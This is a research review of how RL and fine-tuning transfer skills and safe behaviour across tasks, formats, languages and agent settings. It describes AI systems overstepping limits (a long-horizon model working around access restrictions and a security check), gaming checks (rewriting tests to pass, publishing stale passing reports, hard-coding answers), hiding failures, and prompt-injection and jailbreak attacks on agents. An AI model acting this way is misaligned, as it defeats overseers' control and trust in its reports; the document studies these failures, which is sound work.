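In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. Models trained with RL transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Since the models also differed in size and data, Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base.

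Both versions of the model trained on the same mathematics problems. The supervised fine-tuning version imitated correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, while the RL version wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Benchmark | Before | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
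| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods did about equally well in mathematics, science and planning. On other tasks, the supervised model got much worse, while the RL model held steady or improved. The RL model gained less than a point on IFEval, so "transfer" there mostly means that mathematics training didn't lower the score.

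To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index:

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other benchmarks}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

An index above zero means positive transfer, but the separate benchmark scores are more informative. The index averages gains relative to the starting score, so benchmarks with low starting scores dominate it. The supervised model's planning score rose more than sixfold, which easily outweighs its loss in code and gives it a positive index for reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

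Huan and colleagues also measured how much training changed the probabilities the model assigned to each word. Supervised fine-tuning changed them much more, including on prompts unrelated to mathematics. When asked to write a resignation email, the supervised model filled its output with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were working through a hard problem. This habit may also explain the score of 2.3 on HaluEval. The benchmark asks yes-or-no questions, so a score that low probably means the model seldom gave a readable answer.

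However, the experiment changed the source of the text as well as the training method, since the supervised model imitated another model's text and the RL model learned from its own. *Omni-Thinker* includes a supervised model that imitated its own correct answers in all four domains. That model kept its scores in mathematics and code, but its writing score fell from 74.2 to 44.2, whereas joint RL raised the writing score to 83.0. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own text can therefore still damage a skill, even one that is in the training data.

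### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents must handle new tools and new kinds of feedback as well as new questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters as agents, each in one of five text environments, and tested each agent in the other four. The environments were online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, crafting items in a game, household chores, and moving around a grid.

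On average, the 7-billion-parameter agents gained 41 points in the environment they had trained in and just over 3 points in the others, though some scores in the others rose or fell much more. Training on search raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1 but lowered the household score from 26.6 to 16.8. Training on the grid lowered the shopping score to 10.3. A new environment seems to limit transfer more than greater difficulty does here, since agents trained only on easy shopping tasks improved by 60 points on hard ones.

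Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, report a worse pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. In their preliminary experiments, scores in held-out environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. They then looked for training environments that do less damage, repeating each run with three random seeds. The better environments gave the agent more information to read at each step and required longer planning, while realism did not matter. For example, Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than household chores did, even though the laboratory tasks resemble the chores.

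Both studies measured transfer from a single environment, but developers usually train on several. Xi and colleagues found that mixing environments improved the overall balance of scores, and that training on one environment after another caused little forgetting. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that the mixture has to include some practice with tools. RL on mathematics, code, science or instruction following did not improve tool use when each was the only training domain. When the mixture included tool-use tasks, joint training beat training on those tasks alone by 1.6 points. Beam is a partial exception, because it improved at web search before its RL included any search tasks.

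### Why some skills transfer and others don't

One proposed cause of uneven transfer between domains is how much of each domain the model saw in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics, code and science improved after RL on almost any domain, while logic, simulation and tables mostly needed training on their own data. Yang, Wang and colleagues similarly found that RL on science, logic or puzzles raised their model's mathematics score by 18 to 24 points, but its logic score rose by 77 points after training on logic and by no more than 13 after training on anything else. Both groups suggest that RL draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, where the data contains plenty of mathematics and few logic puzzles.

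Neither study varied the pretraining data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues offer some indirect support. Given 64 attempts per problem, their 7-billion-parameter base model solved as many competition mathematics problems as the RL-trained version, so RL had mainly made existing solutions more likely. On a logic puzzle, however, the RL-trained model could solve problems that the base model did not solve even with many attempts. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing the hypothesis by adding midtraining on some environments. Skills in those environments survived later RL on other environments, but skills in environments left out of midtraining deteriorated.

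Another explanation is that tasks share reasoning steps. Li, Pan and colleagues use it to explain why mathematics and puzzles benefit each other. In *To Mix or To Merge*, RL on mathematics raised the GPQA score to 58.5, while RL on science itself raised it only to 53.8, perhaps because the questions require more calculation than scientific knowledge. Shared reasoning is a plausible explanation, but neither study identified the shared steps or removed them to see whether the transfer disappeared.

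The evidence on response length is weaker still. During Cheng and colleagues' single-domain runs, answers became longer in mathematics and science and shorter in code, logic and tables. A model that learns brevity from one task might cut its reasoning short on another, but Cheng and colleagues observed the lengths without controlling them.

The order of training has large effects on scores. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained on science and then mathematics, the science score ended at 25.4. With mathematics first, it reached 40.8. In a comparison with three domains, training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave a logic score of 87.3. The reverse order gave 63.8, even though no later training could have made the model forget logic. Besides later training making a model forget, earlier training can limit what it learns later, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity.

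*Omni-Thinker* orders training tasks by measuring how RL on each one changes accuracy on the others, and puts first the tasks that later training harms least. The resulting order was code, mathematics, general questions, then writing. Training in this order beat joint training in all four domains and single-domain training in all but code. The study attributes part of the benefit to randomness in the model's output, which training on writing increases and training on code or mathematics reduces. To test this, Li, Zhou and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 1.0 to 1.2 while training on general questions. The score on those questions dropped from 51.4 to 13.9. This shows that too much randomness can ruin a skill, but it does not show how much of the ordering effect randomness explains.

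Experiments support two further causes. Cheng and colleagues varied difficulty by training on either a full set of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. Training on the mostly hard set raised the score on a mathematics competition by 5.9 points but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple coding problems, by 9.2. Liu and colleagues found that adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what agents saw during training consistently improved their performance in other environments.

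### Why a gain in skill says nothing about conduct

When joint training makes a model better at research but nobody has measured its honesty on that task, the improvement alone is not enough to conclude that honest reporting has probably carried over too. A test result is evidence of honesty only if an honest model would be more likely to produce it than a dishonest one. Most of the scores in these studies, including Beam's search score, count only correct answers, which honest and dishonest models can both give.

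The rewards also fail to measure candour. Cheng and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so a model that admitted it could not solve a problem earned no more than one that confidently made up a solution. Improvement under this reward is therefore no reason to expect more candour on other tasks. Even abilities closely related to the task can decline unnoticed. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that joint training matched the benchmark scores of models trained separately and then merged, but severely degraded the model's ability to verify the steps of its own work.

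A gain in skill can make declining honesty look like an improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model runs 100 experiments per project. Before joint training, 50 fail and the model discloses 40% of the failures, leaving 30 hidden. After training, only 30 fail, but the model discloses 20% of them, leaving 24 hidden. The number of hidden failures per project has dropped from 30 to 24, although the model is half as likely to disclose a failure. On a harder project where 80 experiments fail, it would hide 64 failures, compared with 48 at the old disclosure rate.

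## Why safe behaviour can stay tied to the form of the training tasks

A language model learns its skills from pretraining text in almost every layout people use, but it learns safe behaviour from fewer and more similar examples. Anthropic, for instance, found that its safety data for Claude 4 was mostly chat. A model can therefore understand a new kind of task that its safety training did not cover, and carry it out without the safe behaviour it shows elsewhere.

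Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early statement of this idea in *Jailbroken*, a study of why safety training fails when users try to trick a model out of refusing. They called the idea mismatched generalisation.

Under the first-order formula, training a model to refuse a harmful request in chat helps it refuse the same request in another form only if the gradients for the two forms roughly align. Skill depends less on such transfer, because pretraining has usually included direct practice with the other form. In the running example, the model may have learned to mention failures when a test log lists them just before it writes its summary. A research report has no such log, so the model lacks that cue to disclose failures, even if it writes excellent reports.

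A task's form here means anything about its presentation that can change without changing how the model should behave. This includes the wording, the language, the kind of answer expected, whether tools are available and the length of the work.

### Changing the question or the kind of harm

Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests, each presented in three ways. In the first task, the model simply received the request, and it failed if a classifier judged its answer harmful. In the multiple-choice task, it saw a refusal and a harmful answer and had to pick the better one. In the judging task, it had to label a given answer safe or unsafe. These are the failure rates of four of the models, in per cent:

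| Model | Writing an answer | Multiple choice | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0 | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1 | 66.1 | 43.0 |

Every model wrote harmful answers to at most 3% of the plain requests, but all of them did worse on the other two tasks. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that a good refusal rate on one task can be a poor predictor of behaviour on a related task.

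It does not show that the models became dangerous when the question changed. A model that picks the wrong option has not helped anyone do harm, and recognising harm is partly a skill. Llama 3's score on the multiple-choice task was worse than guessing, which would fail half the time. After three worked examples in the prompt, its failure rate fell to 23.4%, so it had much of the necessary ability and was probably struggling with the format. (The same kind of help raised GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate from 6.5% to 24.7%.)

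Llama 2 13B failed 31.6% of the multiple-choice questions, almost half of them because it refused to choose an answer. Its tendency to refuse had carried over to a task where refusing was the wrong response.

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and compared each model's scores on different kinds of harm and attack within the same test. Their generalisation gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest category scores, averaged over tests and models. For example, a model that scores 97, 95, 92, 88 and 80 on five kinds of harm in a test has a gap of 17 points on that test.

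The average gap was 16.8 points in tests of ordinary safe behaviour and 47.0 points in tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of refusing. A model that resists one style of jailbreak may therefore be easy to fool with another. On one test, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others.

Deniz and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, where models learn familiar risks but not a more general principle. That is plausible, but they did not vary the training data, and some categories may be harder than others. The gap is also a difference between extremes, so it tends to grow with the number of categories and with chance variation in small ones.

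Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 51.4 to 90.2, while the privacy score fell from 91.1 to 69.4. Anyone tracking only jailbreak resistance would have missed the decline in privacy.

### The same meaning in an unfamiliar text

To separate safe behaviour from understanding, an experiment has to measure both on the same change of form. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, did this with an artificial rule that rewrites text in an unfamiliar but fully reversible form. They measured $U$, the share of ordinary tasks a model solves, and $A$, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. (Two judge models both had to rate the response as harmful.) They then compared the changes in the two measures:

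$$\Delta U = U_{\text{rewritten}} - U_{\text{familiar}}, \qquad \Delta A = A_{\text{rewritten}} - A_{\text{familiar}}$$

If understanding and safe behaviour carried over equally well, both changes would be small. The researchers call it alignment–utility asymmetry when $\Delta U$ is small but $\Delta A$ is large.

Models could not work with the rewritten text at first, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on it. These are the results, in per cent, for Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on harmless tasks only:

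| Measure | Rewritten, before fine-tuning | Familiar, after | Rewritten, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.0 | 42.3 | 41.7 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.0 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 67.0 | 64.3 |
| Harmful responses (AdvBench) | 0.0 | 1.7 | 40.3 |

As the zeros in the first column show, the model looked perfectly safe in the new form when it could not yet do tasks in that form. It began to give harmful responses as soon as it learned to do them. A good safety score on an unfamiliar kind of task may therefore mean only that the model cannot yet do the harmful thing.

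On HarmBench, which covers a broader range of harm, the rate of harmful responses rose from 14% on familiar text to 66% on rewritten text. But a tenth of the fine-tuning data in that run was harmful requests with compliant answers, so some of the rise came from training on those examples. With only harmless data, the rate rose from 4.7% to 46.0%, which is better evidence that safe behaviour failed to transfer.

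Two larger models, Gemma-4-31B and Llama3-70B, showed the same pattern. Their scores on the three skill benchmarks changed by at most four points, while harmful responses on AdvBench rose from 11% to 67% for Gemma and from 2% to 63% for Llama. The pattern did not hold for every model. Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly all its mathematical skill on rewritten text, and Mistral-7B already gave so many harmful responses to familiar text that the rate could rise little further.

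Exam questions may be too different from harmful requests to compare, so Li and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 100 harmful requests. For example, one asked for an article on protecting endangered species instead of trafficking them. Llama3-8B completed 91.7% of the harmless requests in familiar text and 87.3% in rewritten text, so it could still follow open-ended instructions when the text was rewritten.

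The familiar-text rate of 1.7% is evidence against another possible explanation, that the fine-tuning weakened safe behaviour in general. A further experiment makes that explanation even less likely. When the researchers added examples of refusals in familiar text to the fine-tuning data, the rate of harmful responses to rewritten requests fell only from 40.3% to 38.3%. Adding the same examples in rewritten text reduced it to 8.3%.

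Safe behaviour may stay tied to the form of the training tasks because the model represents harm less distinctly, and only in later layers, when a request is rewritten. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in familiar text. When Li and colleagues applied it to rewritten requests, it did no better than chance in the early layers. In the middle layers, its AUC was about 80%, meaning it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about four times in five.

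The researchers then copied selected activations from the familiar version of each harmful request into the model while it processed the rewritten version. This cut harmful responses from 52% to 2%. The model could still refuse, but the rewritten request did not activate refusal strongly enough. Having the model first write out the request in plain English also reduced harmful responses on AdvBench, from 40.3% to 14.3%.

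Honest reporting is a different behaviour from refusal, and the study's closest result to it concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. GPT-4.1 mini gave the user's favoured answer in 56.0% of cases in familiar text and 70.3% in rewritten text. The fine-tuning data for that run included harmful examples, so it is hard to attribute the whole increase to the change of form.

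It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary work, since developers do not write research tasks in an artificial code. The effect was much smaller in a test with three-turn conversations, where the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning on harmless data was 12.7% in familiar text and 15.3% in rewritten text. The study shows that a model can understand a request and still respond unsafely, but it does not measure how often this happens in normal use.

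### From English to other languages

Translation also changes a text's form while keeping its meaning, and safe behaviour can carry over well across languages. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used preference training only on pairs of English texts, teaching models to favour the less toxic one. The models then wrote less toxic text in other languages too.

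A likely reason for the difference is that multilingual models learn to connect languages during pretraining, so an update on English text partly changes features that other languages share. But the model had to learn the connection between the artificial text and English after pretraining, from a limited set of tasks.

If this is right, safe behaviour should transfer less well to languages that are rare in the pretraining data. Deniz and colleagues warn that it may degrade substantially in languages with little safety data, but they tested only in English and so could not check this. Shared features can also spread harm. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety failures carry over between languages. Success with toxic text does not guarantee success with refusals, because avoiding offensive words is a different task from recognising a dangerous request.

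### From conversation to tool use

In a chat, a model can cause harm only through what it writes. An agent can also send an email, change a file or run a program by making a tool call, a structured command that the surrounding software carries out. Safety training on chat makes written refusals more likely, but it may do little to make harmful tool calls less likely. A model can refuse a request in writing while carrying it out through its tools.

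The clearest comparisons give a model the same requests with and without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) did this with 384 matched sets of harmful requests for each of five models. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. With tools, Command-R-7B made unsafe tool calls for 11% of the requests it had refused in chat, the lowest rate of the five, and Qwen3-14B did so for 54%, the highest.

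With the count restricted in this way, a generally low refusal rate can't explain the result. However, a model that samples its answers may refuse a request once and comply the next time, even in chat. A second chat run would show how much of the difference comes from this randomness.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports a larger effect. With the same model and the same harmful requests, the refusal rate was 58% in chat format and 3% in agent format. In agent format, the best direction in the model's internal activations for separating harmful from harmless requests had an AUC of 0.834 (1 would be perfect separation), lower than in chat. This resembles the weaker signal that Li and colleagues found in rewritten text, but the change of format here occurs in everyday use.

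The effect is sometimes smaller. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text, and found that tool use raised the rate at which they failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. All the models tested got worse on all three benchmarks, so the direction of the effect is consistent, though its size varies greatly between studies.

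A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful help. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put models inside agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, and counted refusals and successful harmful answers separately. GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of direct requests on its own and 8.7% inside a framework called DrugAgent. The rate of successful harmful answers also fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.3%.

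The outcome was very different when an automated attacker kept rewording its requests. GPT-5.5 refused 80% of the time on its own but 6% inside ChemToolAgent, and successful harmful answers rose from 2% to 60%. Refusal rates alone could not have distinguished this case from the previous one.

An agent can also face harmful instructions that its user did not write. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 cases in which the user asks for ordinary office work but someone has planted a harmful instruction in a file, email or web page. The agent works for up to 64 turns and meets the instruction only after more than 40. An attack counts as successful if the agent fully carries out the harmful action.

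The attack success rate ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. These rates come from agents only, so they do not measure a difference between chat and tool use. They are also weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in general, because the researchers refined their cases against leading models.

Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in different agent frameworks. Overall, attacks on it succeeded 40.0% of the time in one framework and 48.6% in another. This is a difference of only about ten cases in 120, so it may partly be chance. But the pattern of failures also changed. The success rate of email attacks rose from 45.0% to 62.5%, while that of attacks through workspace instructions fell from 55.0% to 50.0%. A developer who tests a model in one framework should therefore be cautious about relying on the result in another.

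Some safe behaviour held up well during tool use. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action in any of the professional settings, whereas GPT-5.1 did so in 60–63% of the relevant cases. Averages can hide large differences between kinds of conduct.

### From short tasks to long ones

The length of a task can matter even when the format stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work on its own for very long periods. The company gave some staff monitored access and soon saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added safeguards before restoring limited use.

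In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which said to publish them on a public website. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published the results. Earlier models had tried the same thing but gave up when they met the restrictions.

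In another incident, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and said so in its comments to the user. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. A monitor that checks one action at a time may therefore miss the problem.

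Longer work also creates more opportunities for failure. Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking a restriction at each step and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one breach in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

This gives about 5% for a task of 50 steps and about 86% for a task of 2,000. The model would be just as careful at each step of the long task, but a test made up of short tasks would make it look far safer than it is on long ones. In practice the steps are not independent, since a model that keeps looking for a way past a restriction may become more likely to find one.

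A separate problem is that OpenAI found its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model behaved as intended for longer. This is encouraging because the training targeted a general ability instead of particular violations, but OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement.

OpenAI also introduced monitoring and gave users more control over long sessions, so the lack of serious breaches in the first weeks after access resumed can't be credited to memory training alone. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and it judged the missed ones to be low severity. But this mainly tested the monitoring, which can stop bad conduct without making the model less inclined to it.

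### Which explanation fits which failure

Missing training coverage is the best explanation for failures on short tasks that differ only in form. The experiment with refusal examples supports it directly, because the same examples worked in the new form but hardly at all in the old one. That result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and an artificial text, so it does not prove that the same cause explains failures with tools. A similar experiment could test this by adding refusals in chat format to one training run and the same number in tool format to an otherwise identical run.

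Missing coverage is a less convincing explanation for the model that worked around a security check. The model evidently identified the check as meant to block it, so it did not simply fail to recognise a restriction in an unfamiliar form. Greater persistence is a better explanation, particularly since earlier models had stopped at similar obstacles. This had looked like compliance with permissions, but some of it was probably just a lack of persistence. The two explanations are compatible, since safety training may have included few tasks in which a persistent model had to stop before finishing.

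Forgetting instructions can explain why a model's conduct gets worse over a long run, but not why it refuses a short request in chat and carries it out with tools. Even in long runs, a model may ignore an instruction it remembers. The model that published its results may have forgotten its user's instruction, or it may have remembered it and given the benchmark's instructions priority. Asking the model to state its restrictions before it acts would help distinguish between these explanations. If it states them correctly and still breaks them, better memory will not solve the problem.

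Poor tests can make any of these failures harder to see or create apparent ones. Mou and colleagues had four judge models score the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the failure rate ranged from 14.9% to 38.7% depending on the judge. But all four judges ranked the six models they scored in the same order. Comparing absolute rates from different studies is therefore risky, while comparing two forms within one study is more reliable if the same judge scores both. So poor scoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference between familiar and rewritten text.

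Suppose the developer in the running example finds that the model discloses 95% of failures in coding summaries but only 40% in research reports. The developer could investigate the cause as follows, with enough reports in each comparison to distinguish a real change from chance:

| Possible cause | What to try | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Train one copy on extra candid reports and another on as many extra candid coding summaries | Only the extra reports raise disclosure in reports |
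| Forgotten instructions | Repeat the instruction to disclose failures just before the model writes the report | Disclosure rises without any training |
| Greater persistence | Compare short and long projects, counting omissions per failed experiment as well as per report | Long projects have more omissions per report but the same number per failed experiment |
| Poor tests | Have people check summaries and reports against the full record of the work | The difference shrinks or disappears |

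More than one of these causes could be present. For example, if repeating the instruction raises disclosure from 40% to 60%, forgetting explains part of the problem, but the developer still has to explain why the model leaves out 40% of failures even when the instruction is repeated.

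## How shortcuts rewarded on some tasks spread to others

RL can also teach a model bad habits, and developers want these to stay in the tasks where the model learned them. For example, a flawed test might reward the model for faking success in coding. The harm is much greater if the model then starts to fake success in research reports, where nobody is likely to notice.

A shortcut is a way to earn reward that breaks a task's stated requirements or defeats its purpose. Reward hacking is the familiar kind, but even an accurate score can reward a shortcut. For example, an agent that uses more computing power than it is allowed to may get more real work done, which would increase a reward that measures work.

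In 2024 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on several tasks with flawed scores made the model exploit flaws in other tasks about 2.6 times as often. But at least half of the training prompts could be exploited, probably a far larger share than in ordinary training. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) varied this share.

### Tasks on which breaking a rule pays

Shen built tasks that the agent can complete within the rules, but in which at least one violation earns more reward than any compliant attempt could. Shen verified both properties by running reference solutions through the same tools the agent would use.

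Three of the tasks matter most here:

- In the API task, the agent completes jobs with its own computation and with requests to an external service. It has permission for a limited number of requests, but further requests also go through and produce real output.
- In the allocation task, the agent distributes resources over several periods and can spend more than its authorised total.
- In the validation task, the agent repairs a piece of work and publishes a test report on it. It can raise its score by publishing an old report that shows a pass, without finishing the repair.

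The instructions always state the rules. Shen counts a violation whenever the agent breaks a rule during an attempt, even if the agent corrects it later. To count as profitable, a violation must also earn more than the best compliant attempt could.

Shen started with Qwen3.5-4B and trained it on task reward alone. In the validation task, the model went from committing violations in 1 of 48 attempts to committing them in all 48. Its reported scores approached the maximum, but the repair work it actually did fell from 0.926 to 0.208 (out of 1), even in a version of the task with looser rules. In the API task, it did more real work than before but violated permissions more often. On nine API cases where the starting model had committed no violations in 36 attempts, the trained model committed them in 32 of 36.

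### How large a penalty has to be

Shen also trained models with a penalty $\lambda$, which training subtracts from the reward of any attempt that breaks a rule. Let $V_s$ be the highest reward a violating attempt can earn and $V_c$ the highest a compliant one can earn. Compliance is the better strategy when

$$V_c > V_s - \lambda, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \lambda > V_s - V_c$$

Suppose the best violation earns a reward of 0.9 and the best compliant attempt earns 0.6. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the violation's reward to 0.7, which is still higher than 0.6. A penalty of 0.3 produces a tie, and any larger penalty gives compliance the higher reward. Shen used a penalty of 1, which would reduce the violation's reward to −0.1.

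The model learns only from the attempts it makes, which may not include the best compliant or rule-breaking ones. Shen used GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to its group's average. Suppose four attempts at one task score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the first breaks a rule. The average is 0.6, so the violation gets a relative score of +0.3 and becomes more likely. A penalty of 1 for the violation lowers the average to 0.35, so the violation gets −0.45 and the compliant attempts get +0.25, +0.15 and +0.05.

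These are the results for the API task, with 48 attempts per model. The first three rows are in per cent, under the tighter limit on requests:

| Measure | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 27.1 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| Profitable violation | 12.5 | 70.8 | 0.0 |
| Task completed, no violation | 72.9 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
| Real work when the limit is higher (out of 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

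In one pair of cases that were identical except for the limit, the model trained with the penalty made 9 requests to the external service under the lower limit and 17 under the higher one, with no violations in either case. The model had therefore not simply learned to avoid the service.

The penalty was much less effective on a model that had already learned to break the rules. When Shen trained one such model further, it broke the rules in 44 of 48 API attempts after training with task reward alone, and in 34 of 48 after training with the penalty. GRPO may explain part of this. If every attempt in a group breaks a rule, the penalty lowers all the rewards equally and the relative scores stay the same. At a violation rate of 92%, about half of all groups of eight independent attempts would contain no compliant attempt for the model to learn from. Shen did not test this explanation.

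The threshold also assumes that the developer catches every violation. Shen could catch them all because the environments record each action. If the developer catches only a share $p$ of violations, the average penalty is $p\lambda$, so the condition becomes $p\lambda > V_s - V_c$. With $\lambda = 1$ and the rewards above, the developer would have to catch more than 30% of violations, which is easy for coding summaries but may not be possible for research reports.

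### A quarter of the training tasks is enough

To vary how often breaking a rule pays, Shen paired each conflict task with an ordinary version. The two involve the same work and the same reward, but the ordinary version grants enough permission that the profitable actions break no rule. One model trained on a mixture with 25% conflict tasks and another trained on conflict tasks only. Neither received a penalty. After equal amounts of training, their results under the tighter limits were as follows, in per cent:

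| Share of conflict tasks | API: profitable violations | API: completed without violation | Allocation: profitable violations | Allocation: completed without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8 | 70.8 | 25.0 | 47.9 |
| 100% | 81.3 | 16.7 | 37.5 | 8.3 |

A lower share of conflict tasks delayed profitable violations but did not prevent them. At this stage, the 25% mixture looks fairly safe on the API task, since the starting model already had a violation rate of 12.5%. After 128 updates on a 25% mixture, however, profitable violations reached 97.9% on the API task and 83.3% on the allocation task. Models trained with larger shares of conflict tasks ended at 95.8% on the API task, though after different amounts of training.

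The ordinary tasks did not penalise heavy use of the service, so the model had no incentive to unlearn the shortcut. They may even have encouraged it by rewarding the same actions when the model had permission.

A developer who measured only skill would have rated the final model highly, because it did all the work available in the API task when it had permission to use the service freely. Shen expects real training data to contain similar conflicts and suspects that some are unavoidable at scale. That seems likely, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are in practice. Shen also trained only one model for each condition in these comparisons, so it is unclear how much the rates would vary between training runs.

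### What reached the tasks left out of training

The penalty's effects carried over best when the task stayed the same and only the rule changed. In training, the API limit applied to all accounts together, but in one later test each account had its own limit. The starting model committed profitable violations in 15 of 96 attempts, the model trained on task reward alone in 75, and the model trained with the penalty in 3.

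Shen then tested models on tasks that their training had left out. One pair of models trained only on the validation task and faced new allocation tasks. Another pair trained on the API and allocation tasks and faced workflows in which the evidence needed for publication changes along the way. For example, an agent finishes its work and obtains a passing report, and the owner then changes the testing rule, so the agent has to renew the report before it publishes. All figures are in per cent:

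| Training tasks | New task and measure | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Allocation: profitable violations | 32.3 | 45.2 | 27.4 |
| Validation | Allocation: any violation | 62.9 | 74.2 | 62.9 |
| API and allocation | Changing evidence: completed without violation | 67.2 | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| API and allocation | Changing evidence and permissions: completed without violation | 42.2 | 45.3 | 56.3 |

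The penalty on the validation task cut profitable violations on the allocation task to 27.4%, from 45.2% with training on task reward alone. The starting model's rate was 32.3%, however, and the 5-point difference between it and the penalized model could easily be chance. With the penalty, violations of any kind were exactly as common as before training. The penalty therefore seems to have kept shortcuts from spreading to the allocation task, but not to have reduced violations there below their starting level.

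The changing-evidence result more strongly suggests that good conduct itself carried over, because the model trained with the penalty also beat the starting model by 22 points. Overspending a limit and publishing an outdated report are different violations, so the model must have learned something broader than how to count its requests. All three models completed all the real work, so the improvement in conduct did not reduce task completion.

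The trained behaviour carried over better to some settings than others. Shen gave the same changing-evidence workflow new descriptions and tool names. The model trained with the penalty completed 87.5% of attempts without a violation in a warehouse setting but only 45.8% in a public-services setting. All these tasks were also built by the same process and stated their rules in the instructions. Many research tasks have neither clear rules nor a record of every breach, so the results may not extend to them.

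The evidence that shortcuts reached excluded tasks is weaker. Training on task reward alone made conduct worse in three of the four rows above, by 11 to 14 points. Each model made only 62 to 64 attempts, two per task, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. Shen also examined individual attempts at a task that required repairing software and publishing its test results. A model trained on other reporting tasks replaced the results by hand in 2 of 24 attempts, which the starting model never did. The replaced results were truthful, and the violation earned no extra reward. In 1 of 24 attempts at another excluded task, the model gained from a violation by publishing an outdated report, receiving full reward for about a fifth of the repair work.

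### A different exploit on the new task

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that reward hacking spreads. The model is trained on an arithmetic game in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so instead of solving the puzzle it can change the target or rewrite the test to always pass. A separate check determines whether the arithmetic is right.

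Of eight models that went straight to RL in this environment, only two learned to cheat. The others received supervised fine-tuning first, on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common practice, the researchers kept every solution that passed its test, but about 1.2% of these passed by cheating. Most of the larger models then learned to cheat during RL, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in more than 96% of its final attempts. Llama 3.1 8B barely cheated even after the same fine-tuning, so the effect depends on the model.

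To see whether the habit spread, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models ordinary coding problems from HumanEval. The models could see at most three of the tests for each problem. A grader looked for solutions that hard-coded the expected answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did this rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after RL.

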